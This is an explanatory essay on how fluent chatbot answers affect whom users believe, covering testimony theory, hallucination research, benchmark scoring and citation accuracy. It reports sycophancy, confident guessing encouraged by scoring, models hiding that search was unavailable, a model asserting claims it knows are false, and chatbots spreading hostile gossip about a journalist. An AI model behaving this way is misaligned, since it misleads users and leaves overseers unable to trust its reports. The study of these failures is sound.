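# Epistemic harms of chatbots: how fluent AI answers affect who is believed as an expert and what users accept as true

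## How people decide whom to believe, and what chatbots change

An epistemic harm is damage to someone's ability to gain or share knowledge, or to their standing as a person who knows. Chatbots can do such damage because they answer almost any question in fluent, confident prose, and most users have few ways to check the answers. A patient may come away from a chatbot with a false belief about a drug, and may then stop believing a pharmacist who gave the right advice. Chatbots can also correct mistakes and support what the pharmacist said, so experiments are needed to measure how much harm they do, and sometimes whether they do harm or good. The underlying problem of how people decide whom to believe when they cannot check a claim themselves is much older than computers.

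### Who asks chatbots, and for what

A chatbot is a program that answers a user's typed questions in full sentences and lets the user ask more. It runs on a large language model, which produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot in the United States, ahead of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

In June 2026, 51% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots. The figure was 49% in February, a difference small enough to be noise, but only a third in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, gives the fullest breakdown of uses. About a quarter used chatbots every day. 42% used them to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. Many people also read AI-written answers without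 opening a chatbot, since 60% said they read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results.

Medical use looks larger when survey questions are more specific. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked 3,488 adults about eight reasons for consulting a chatbot on health, and 34% named at least one. A quarter of all adults had used a chatbot to try to find out what was causing their symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all of these health users found the information at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one may well find both helpful. Doctors and other providers remain a much more common source than chatbots. In a Pew survey from October 2025, 85% of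 adults got health information from providers at least sometimes and 22% got it from chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*.

The best figures on legal questions are British. The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. Among people aged 18 to 24, the share was 26%. Respondents came from an online panel, whose members are probably more at ease with software than the average person, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

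### Knowledge on someone else's word

People say they know their own birthdays, which they learned from their parents. Robin K. Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, used this example in *Communications of the ACM* to explain what philosophers call testimony, a statement that someone offers as true and that a hearer may come to believe on the speaker's word. Testimony in this sense includes teaching, timetables, news reports and a stranger's directions to a restaurant, as well as statements made in court. Most philosophers agree, as Gelfert (2018) puts it in *Testimony*, that relying on testimony may be the only way to gain anything like the breadth of knowledge people think they have.

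But people also tell each other falsehoods, and philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before believing someone. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a master's thesis in philosophy, illustrates the disagreement with an example. A friend who is usually right about such things says that the main road is closed, and so does a new neighbour the hearer knows nothing about. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, so the friend's word is enough but the neighbour's is not. Anti-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe the neighbour too, as long as there is no reason for doubt.

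Both camps can accept that facts about the speaker matter a lot. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagined a driver sitting in a parked car with her eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. She has some reason to believe him, but she loses it when she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold.

### The novice and the expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote that 2001 paper about a harder case, in which the hearer cannot simply open her eyes. He defined an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust the ones she has. Suppose two apparent experts contradict each other. The statements that would settle the dispute are what Goldman called esoteric, meaning that the novice has no way of her own to find out whether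 they are true. Since she cannot judge the claim, she has to judge the people who make it. An earlier philosopher, John Hardwig, had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought that it need not be, and he named five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

- the arguments that the experts offer for their views and against their rivals'
- the agreement of other experts
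- the judgment of third parties on the experts' competence, which includes formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A patient whose chatbot contradicts her doctor faces Goldman's problem, with a program in place of one of the experts. A patient who asks only the chatbot has to decide whether to believe it, and the same five kinds of evidence can help her decide, to the extent that she has them.

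She can get as many **arguments** as she wants by asking for reasons and raising objections. Goldman distinguished two ways in which this might help. If a novice can verify the premises and see that they support the conclusion, the argument justifies her belief directly, and it makes no difference who offered it. A user who follows a chatbot's arithmetic line by line has this kind of justification. But most expert arguments rest on premises that only specialists can check, so the novice can only judge how well each side argues. If one side answers every objection and the other answers none, she infers that the first probably knows more. Goldman considered this inference reasonable but delicate. He warned in particular against relying on quickness and smoothness, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can show without superior knowledge.

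The inference is weaker still with a chatbot. DuVall observes that a language model can produce a reply to almost any objection, whereas a human expert would probably keep quiet if she could not stand behind her answer. A chatbot's style is also weaker evidence of knowledge. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, notes that people who learn to write like physicists usually pick up some physics, so readers can treat the style as a sign of knowledge. But a model that imitates existing text acquires the style whether or not the content is right.

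**Agreement** among experts looks like stronger evidence, and Goldman used a little probability theory to show when it is. Let H be the claim, X the event that one expert believes it, and Y the event that another does. The two experts' agreement should shift the novice's confidence according to this product:

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

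The left-hand fraction measures how strongly X's opinion alone supports the claim. If X believes claims of this kind 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false, the fraction is 4. If Y is equally reliable and independent of X, the right-hand fraction is also 4, and the two multiply to 16. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, the right-hand fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing, and the same is true of a thousand such disciples. Goldman shows more generally that Y's agreement adds nothing whenever Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right.

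A chatbot user gets some of this evidence, but in a form that is hard to weigh. DuVall argues that a model's answers tend to follow the consensus in the text it learned from. Hill, in Communications of the ACM, considers this the useful part, because the user learns what many people say on the topic. But the user cannot see how many people said it or whether they copied one another. Magnus holds that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than consulting one. Goldman's fraction explains why, since models that learned from much the same text may well make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure how far they do so, and models from different companies could turn out to be partly independent.

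The obvious remedy is to check other sources too. Bailey (2025), in the opinion piece *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that chatbots discourage this because they give a single finished answer instead of a page of search results to compare. In the British legal survey, however, only 6% of chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone, and chatbot users had drawn on 3.7 sources on average, against 1.9 for everyone else. This does not refute Bailey, since people who consult many sources may simply be more likely to try chatbots too, and a legal dispute justifies more effort than an idle question. But it does make it hard to assume that people usually stop at the chatbot's answer.

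Chatbots mostly lack **credentials**. Goldman treated a degree or licence as a summary of expert agreement, since established experts certify a newcomer when they are satisfied with what she knows. A chatbot can earn something similar only if experts test its answers. They have done so in some fields, and DuVall cites chemistry, where certain models beat human chemists on some problems but got easier questions wrong. Such a result applies only to the model and field tested. Strength in organic chemistry is not a reason to trust the same model on combinatorics, and the company may alter the model after the test. Users can also get a chatbot to sound like a qualified professional just by asking. One query published in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) begins "Act as a senior UK family law solicitor". Bailey adds that answers also gain credibility from appearing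 inside search engines and email programs that people already trust.

**Interests** are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about a human expert, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A chatbot has no financial stake of its own, but its maker has commercial interests and can adjust the model to favour some answers. The text the model learned from also carries its writers' biases. A user knows in general that the company wants her custom, but she can't tell whether that has affected a particular answer.

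The remaining evidence is the expert's **track record**, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best. He argued that novices can use it even if they couldn't judge the expert's past answers when they were given, because esoteric claims can become checkable with time. Almost nobody can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there will know on the day. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can see that the mechanic's repair worked.

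A chatbot user is in some ways better able to judge her source's track record than a patient choosing a surgeon. She can ask the program fifty questions in an afternoon and quickly find out whether a recipe worked or a printer was fixed. It is harder to tell from those successes whether the next answer will be right. Magnus argues that a human source's good record on familiar ground is a reason to trust the source a little beyond it, because it would be a strange coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the hearer's did. His counterexample is ChatGPT 3.5, which through 2023 could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well and then give a flatly wrong account of a closely related but obscure thesis. Later models may well handle both, but only testing can show how uneven their reliability still is. Whatever the model, users never get to check many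 of the medical and legal answers they receive. A cough may go away whether or not the diagnosis was right, and a tenant who doesn't sue because she was told she had no case will not learn that she would have won.

DuVall and Magnus cover similar material but reach different conclusions. DuVall concludes that a chatbot can be a credible expert in some fields, on the rule that an expert who meets even one of eleven criteria is at least minimally credible. That standard is low enough that a machine that only repeated majority opinion would meet it. Magnus concludes that chatbots frustrate most of the ordinary ways of judging a source, though he does not claim to have proved that nobody can ever trust one. Judged by Goldman's list, Magnus's conclusion fits better for a user alone at her keyboard, and DuVall's fits better for the few users who have good test results on the model and the subject.

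### Two forms of harm

When this judgment goes wrong, the user may believe something false. She may also believe something true without adequate grounds, which is less obviously a harm. DuVall describes a student who asks ChatGPT which philosopher is at the origin of anti-reductionism and gets the correct answer, Thomas Reid. DuVall's intuition is that the student needs more evidence to know this, either from another source or about ChatGPT's reliability on such questions. Nothing bad has happened to him yet, but he would have believed a wrong name just as readily, and the same habit will mislead him on other questions.

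The other form of harm falls on people who know something but whom others believe less than they should. A source is reliable if it is usually right, and credible if hearers think it is competent and truthful. Hearers can be wrong about this. A person has a credibility deficit when others believe her less than her reliability warrants, and a credibility excess when they believe her more.

Listeners can give a speaker less credibility than his knowledge warrants (a deficit) or more (an excess). In a deficit, a teenager who has repaired bicycles every weekend for years warns a customer that his brake cable is about to snap, but the customer ignores him because he assumes a boy of that age cannot know much. When prejudice causes the deficit, the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls the wrong testimonial injustice. In an excess, a dinner guest with a doctorate in musicology explains a neighbour's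 tax problem, and his title and confident manner persuade the whole table that the matter is settled.

Chatbots can receive too much credibility or too little, like the dinner guest or the boy. Too much leads users into false beliefs, and too little makes them miss correct answers. We can't infer from either how much users trust professionals, since someone may overrate a chatbot on tax law and still trust her accountant as much as before. In the British survey, 33.9% of chatbot users had sought a solicitor's advice on their dispute, compared with 44.6% of the others. The gap might reflect a loss of faith in solicitors, but it might equally reflect their fees, and the chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice, a free service, or to a legal helpline.

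Similarly, a fall in trust is a deficit only when the expert deserved that trust. Some people in that survey who already had a lawyer used the chatbot to check the lawyer's work. One was unimpressed to learn that the solicitor handling a property purchase had verified a building's height on Google Maps. If that was careless, the client now judges the solicitor more accurately, but if it was normal and adequate practice, the solicitor has lost credibility he deserved to keep.

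## How chatbots produce plausible answers, and when these deserve belief

How much credibility a chatbot deserves depends on how often it is right about the kind of question being asked. Its makers build it in stages, and each stage rewards something slightly different. Some of these rewards favor true answers, but they also favor answers that only look true.

### Predicting text

A language model first learns to predict how the texts in an enormous collection continue, a stage engineers call pretraining. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is given the tokens so far. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) compares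 this to a random walk through a network of tokens. Engineers can adjust how often the program picks less probable tokens, but none of the settings takes into account whether the resulting sentence is true.

True statements still have an advantage, because people usually write them down more often than any particular false alternative. Countless texts give Einstein's date of birth and nearly all of them agree, so the probable continuation is also the right one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that large models seldom err on facts that come up so often. But a popular misconception has the same advantage. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on an earlier mathematical theory by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, makes this explicit. That theory defines a fact as a statement that the source documents may contain, so a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates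 when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, whether or not Wikipedia is accurate. In ordinary use, a hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact.

Cleaning up the source texts would not solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proved that a model can learn from nothing but true statements and still produce false ones. Their proof compares writing with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. Take a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and let the model sort them by counting a statement as true whenever it gives that statement a probability above a certain cut-off. Then

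$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err-sort is the share of the test statements that it sorts wrongly. V and E are the numbers of valid and false replies that a question allows. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that fall above the cut-off. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

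For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about half a percent. If the model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays, the formula implies that at least about 19% of what it writes about them will be false. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular date cannot infer it. It produces a date anyway because the texts it imitates rarely contain "I don't know".

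For patternless facts like these, Kalai and colleagues also show that the error rate should be at least about as large as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find new ones, and a model trained on many facts mentioned only once will likewise face many questions about facts missing from its training text. In May 2025, three popular chatbots that were not searching the web each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

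Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looked up questions in a fixed database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would predict text very poorly, so pretraining alone will not produce such a program.

### Training on preferences

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Companies therefore train it further to act as an assistant. In the most familiar method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model.

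Training a model on people's comparisons of answers favours truth when those people can recognise it. Kalai and colleagues credit such methods with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which models pick up from web text during pretraining. But someone who cannot check an answer can only reward what seems right, which may mean rewarding a confident tone, a lot of detail or agreement with the user. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

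Even expert graders can accidentally reward appearances. HealthBench, a test OpenAI uses for health questions, grades answers against lists of points written by physicians. Longer answers are more likely to include a listed point, so OpenAI now corrects the scores for length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the correction lowers the score of an older model, GPT-5.5, from 57.2 to 51.8 on the version for clinicians. HealthBench is a test, but training a model with a grader that has the same weakness would presumably teach it to write long answers.

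Preference training can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4. The probabilities that the model assigned to its multiple-choice answers matched its success rate well at first, but less well after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the problem persists. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" when it tested Claude Opus 5 in which the model answered confidently despite being uncertain.

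### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that this overconfidence survives further training because most benchmarks reward guessing. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models, and most give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy even when p is 1%.

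The remedy they propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Pick a confidence threshold t, and deduct t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. A guess now has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1−t turns this into p(1−t) > (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, but that would put the threshold at two-thirds.) At 60% confidence, a model would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6). At 75% it would break even, and at 90% it would gain 0.6 points. A model with accurate confidence estimates therefore maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence is above 75%.

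Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for an answer of "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than for an answer containing a hallucination.

Grading chatbots only on correct answers can hide large differences in how often they are wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Counting only correct answers, as most exams do, puts the older model slightly ahead. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses three, the older model scores 24 − 225 = −201 per hundred questions and the newer one scores 22 − 78 = −56. Both scores are negative, so even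 the more cautious model answered too often under this rule.

The argument shows what a score-maximising test-taker would do, but it is harder to say how much of the hallucination in actual products comes from this incentive. Companies can evidently resist it, since OpenAI released a model that scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor. But they don't always move in that direction. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its score after subtracting errors was slightly lower.

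### Looking things up

Most chatbots can now search the web and run calculations. The program adds the results to the model's input, so the model continues a text that already contains the relevant documents. Searching can help most with rare facts, which models recall least reliably, and it gives the user links to follow. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report an example in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. In March 2023, when ChatGPT could not search, a philosopher asked both it and Google Search when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. Google gave 1503 and ChatGPT gave 1802.

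A link also makes an answer look better, whether or not the linked page supports it. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how often cited sources support chatbots' claims. They wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the chatbots had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then fetched the full text of the sources, including PDFs, and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether the source existed and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

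Search corrected chatbots' references far more fully than it corrected the claims attached to them. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for 38.6% of its claims without search and 7.0% with it. With search, 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported, down from 83.9% without it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on, the share of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that the models often could not open PDFs, the format in which most research appears. A user who confirms that a cited paper exists therefore learns little about whether it supports the claim.

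Chatbots can also answer without disclosing that they were unable to search. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. Such an answer seems plausible because it reads like the result of research, though nobody did any. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left out the missing search ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which shows that training can make such answers much rarer.

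### Reasoning before the answer

Current models usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. OpenAI trains its models to do this by reinforcement learning, which teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a developer can automate the reward by comparing the result with a known solution, running the code or having software check a proof, so the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on how it looks.

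Reasoning before answering can correct some errors, as an example from Kalai and colleagues shows. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers directly, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts, it answered "2" or "3". The model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, spelled the word out and reliably counted one D.

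Reasoning cannot supply a birthday that the model never learned, but it can help the model detect that the information is missing. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the company's first reasoning models left more questions unanswered than its ordinary ones. The effect on longer answers is less consistent. When Fan and colleagues turned on GPT-5.2's reasoning for legal questions, the share of hallucinated claims fell from 46.4% to between 25.7% and 33.5%, depending on the effort setting. For Claude Opus 4.5, extra effort made almost no difference, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. More reasoning also led to longer answers with more references. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with no reasoning and 920 at the highest setting. These longer answers look more thorough, but they also contain more claims that could be wrong.

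### How often current chatbots are wrong

The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in law, health, business, science, software and the humanities. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. Claude Fable 5.2 does best, with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong, and it declines or gives a partial answer on the remaining 9%. A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models were right only marginally more often than wrong on the original version of the test.

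The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. By my calculation, Fable answers 12% of questions wrongly and fails to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is more than half even though it gets only about one question in eight wrong. Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4%, because it nearly always declines to answer when it doesn't have the right answer. It also answers fewer questions correctly than Fable does, and its net score implies a share of at most about two-thirds. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, presumably because it declines to answer most questions.

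Which model is best therefore depends on how serious an error is. If each wrong answer deducted three points instead of one, Fable's score would drop from 67 to 43, and a more cautious model might score higher.

Questions that call for detailed answers with sources are harder. The models that Fan and colleagues tested date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the results show how much the rates vary with the subject and with search:

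| Hallucination rate (%) | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |

The programming figures count whole responses that contain an error, while the others count individual claims. A true claim also counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it. The 85.6% for medical guidelines therefore means that a user who tried to verify the statements from their citations would usually have failed, not that six out of seven statements were false.

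The rates rose as conversations went on, except in programming. Each new answer builds on the conversation so far, including its mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming the rates fell, probably because users' questions tend to narrow from building something to fixing one function.

Chatbots make fewer errors on well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong, which left little room for improvement. In long answers about widely covered topics, GPT-5 models got only about 1% of their claims wrong, even without search.

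Companies' own error figures need careful reading. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that within hours the figures had become 2% and 9.4%, and that OpenAI went on changing them. OpenAI said the changes were fixes that made the numbers its best estimate. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's in both versions, and OpenAI also found that Astra made substantially fewer errors in conversations where users had complained of a mistake. The improvement is probably real, but figures that change this much within hours are a poor guide to how often a given user will meet an error.

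### Whether a chatbot testifies

A merely plausible answer looks like one a reliable source would give, and it may be true. The two answers tend to differ when the truth is surprising. Someone who guesses the capital of Australia from general impressions will probably say Sydney, while a reliable source will give Canberra.

Most philosophers would deny that a chatbot can give testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this denial to three assumptions: testifiers intend to inform their hearers, others can hold them responsible for what they say, and hearers can trust them in a sense that leaves room for betrayal. On the usual view, people meet all three conditions and machines meet none. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg observed that if a computer gives a false result, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program.

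Yet an utterance can deserve belief without being testimony. People form beliefs from what machines tell them, and often they are right to. Freiman cites Elizabeth Fricker (not Miranda Fricker), who calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" but holds that a traveller who finds out that a machine is speaking keeps her grounds for believing the announcement.

Freiman proposes the term "AI-testimony" for output that states something, that a machine generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that seems to the hearer similar to human speech. The term describes what chatbots do without attributing intentions to them. It does not help users decide what to believe, because a chatbot's description of a hallucinated court case can meet all three conditions, just as its description of a real one can.

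In *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) give more weight to whether the speaker is human. They draw on Paul Faulkner's theory, in which a speaker who sees that a hearer depends on her has a reason to be honest. She also risks her reputation if she is not. A thermometer has no such reasons, and we believe it only because it has proved accurate. They place chatbots with the thermometer, as things we can rely on but cannot trust.

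Chatbots do lack one safeguard against bluffing. A doctor who bluffs risks her reputation, whereas a chatbot has nothing to lose. But something else might serve the same purpose. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, where mistakes have consequences. A penalty of t/(1−t) for errors would introduce similar consequences into a model's training.

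A chatbot can output falsehoods even when it is working properly, so a user cannot assume that a working chatbot is truthful, as she might assume that a working speedometer is accurate. A pretrained model that works perfectly will still get birthdays wrong, by the proof described above. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to go along with instructions to assert claims "it knows to be false" when it judged them to be low in harm. This isn't a breakdown either, whether or not "knows" is taken literally. Neither case fits an argument that Bernard Williams made in 1973, which Álvarez and Espinosa also discuss. Williams thought that a machine cannot be insincere, so if it outputs a falsehood it must have broken down.

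### Bullshit, gossip and epistemia

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to ChatGPT's output. Frankfurt used it for speech by people who do not care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when the same process produces its true and its false sentences. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, where the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what he is doing. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether a program can have intentions.

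The bullshit account fits a model fresh from pretraining. It fits less well after later training, some of which rewards correctness itself. A speaker indifferent to truth would also have no reason to decline a question when he doesn't know the answer, but gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half of the SimpleQA questions and made far fewer errors as a result. Defenders of the account could reply that the developers care about truth but the model still does not. That may be so, but then we can't infer anything about the model's accuracy from the label, because a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense can still be right, even nearly all the time.

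Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler later argued, in *AI Gossip*, that chatbots can gossip as well as bullshit. Gossip, roughly, is evaluative talk about someone who is absent. Their main example is the journalist Kevin Roose, who published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and later found that other chatbots described him in hostile terms. Such gossip harms the person discussed, who may lose credibility with strangers and may not find out why. Gossip is too narrow for a general account of chatbot answers, because most questions are not about people, but it identifies a subject on which errors are especially likely. Private individuals appear in few texts, often only one, and models get rare facts wrong most often, so asking a chatbot about a new colleague is much like asking it for an obscure birthday.

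Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more concerned with the effect on the user. They coined the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that a user feels she knows something without having judged it. Like Bailey, they blame the finished answer that replaces a list of search results. They also make the strong claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. In their view, larger models only become more fluent, and search and other tools make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

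The evidence goes against the claim about machinery. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate, so they carried information about which answers were right. Kalai and colleagues cite further research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its statements were accurate. Search also makes answers better supported as well as more convincing. With search, unsupported content from Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A user who wants a correct answer has little reason to mind if this is still not knowledge, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues could say.

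Their worry about the user applies however the chatbot produces its answers. If she accepts whatever reads well, her belief is poorly grounded even when the chatbot happens to be right, and a more accurate chatbot will give her fewer chances to notice the problem. Experiments on how people judge and accept answers can settle whether users really do stop evaluating them.

### Whether a track record is enough

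Magnus argues that the checks people use on familiar sources do not carry over to chatbots, and recent results partly support him. A real and relevant citation is a fairly good sign that a human author's claim is sound, but in 2026 it often isn't for a chatbot's claim. Users can also test a chatbot by asking about something invented and seeing whether it answers as if the thing were real. Fan and colleagues tried this with 350 short questions, some about made-up paintings and papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to discuss the made-up items but tended to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because their training data contained faint traces of them. A chatbot that handles a trick question correctly may therefore still give a wrong answer when the user asks about something real.

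Reliabilists would reply that she does not need to run such checks herself if someone else has measured how often the chatbot is right. They hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. The best-known defender of this view was Alvin Goldman, who drew up the list of evidence for novices. On this view, a reliable thermometer can justify beliefs about the temperature even though it has no concern for accuracy. Heersmink and colleagues likewise treat beliefs formed from chatbots as related to beliefs formed from instruments, and they hold that users should match their trust to how trustworthy the chatbot is. They doubt that this is easy, because users can't see how the system works and its conversational manner invites them to treat it as a person.

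I see no reason in principle to reject the reliabilist reply, and it settles much of the debate about testimony. If a chatbot answers some kind of question correctly 99% of the time, a user is justified in believing those answers whether or not the chatbot testifies, bullshits or cares.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as "some kind of question". A thermometer measures one quantity, so its maker can test it across the whole range, but a chatbot will answer questions on any subject. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to support 44.8% of its legal claims and 85.6% of its medical ones. With search, it did worse in law than in medicine. A single average would have misled both lawyers and patients. Critics of reliabilism have long raised this objection, known as the generality problem. Any belief comes from many processes at once, such as "asking a chatbot", "asking Claude about medicine"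 and "asking Claude Opus 4.5 with search about a treatment guideline". These differ in reliability, and reliabilism has no rule for which one counts. In practice, a narrower description is more informative, but it is less likely that anyone has tested the process it describes.

However, sorting questions by obscurity may be more useful than sorting them by subject. In their experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues found no clear difference between subjects such as history, geography and science, but obscurity did matter, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' theory. A user can often judge how obscure a fact is. Many textbooks explain how vaccines work, while a particular paragraph of a regional planning decision may exist in only one document. If a chatbot has answered well about widely documented facts, that is some reason to believe its next answer about such a fact,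 even in another field.

A track record could apply to still more questions if the model reliably declined whenever it was likely to be wrong. Users would then need to know only how often its definite answers are right. On Artificial Analysis's test of difficult questions, about 87% of Claude Fable 5.2's definite answers were right (79 right against 12 wrong). Someone choosing a topic for a pub quiz could reasonably accept those odds. But she might want to be at least 99% sure of a drug dose, so she should check it with a pharmacist or in the official leaflet.

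## How users judge an answer from its wording

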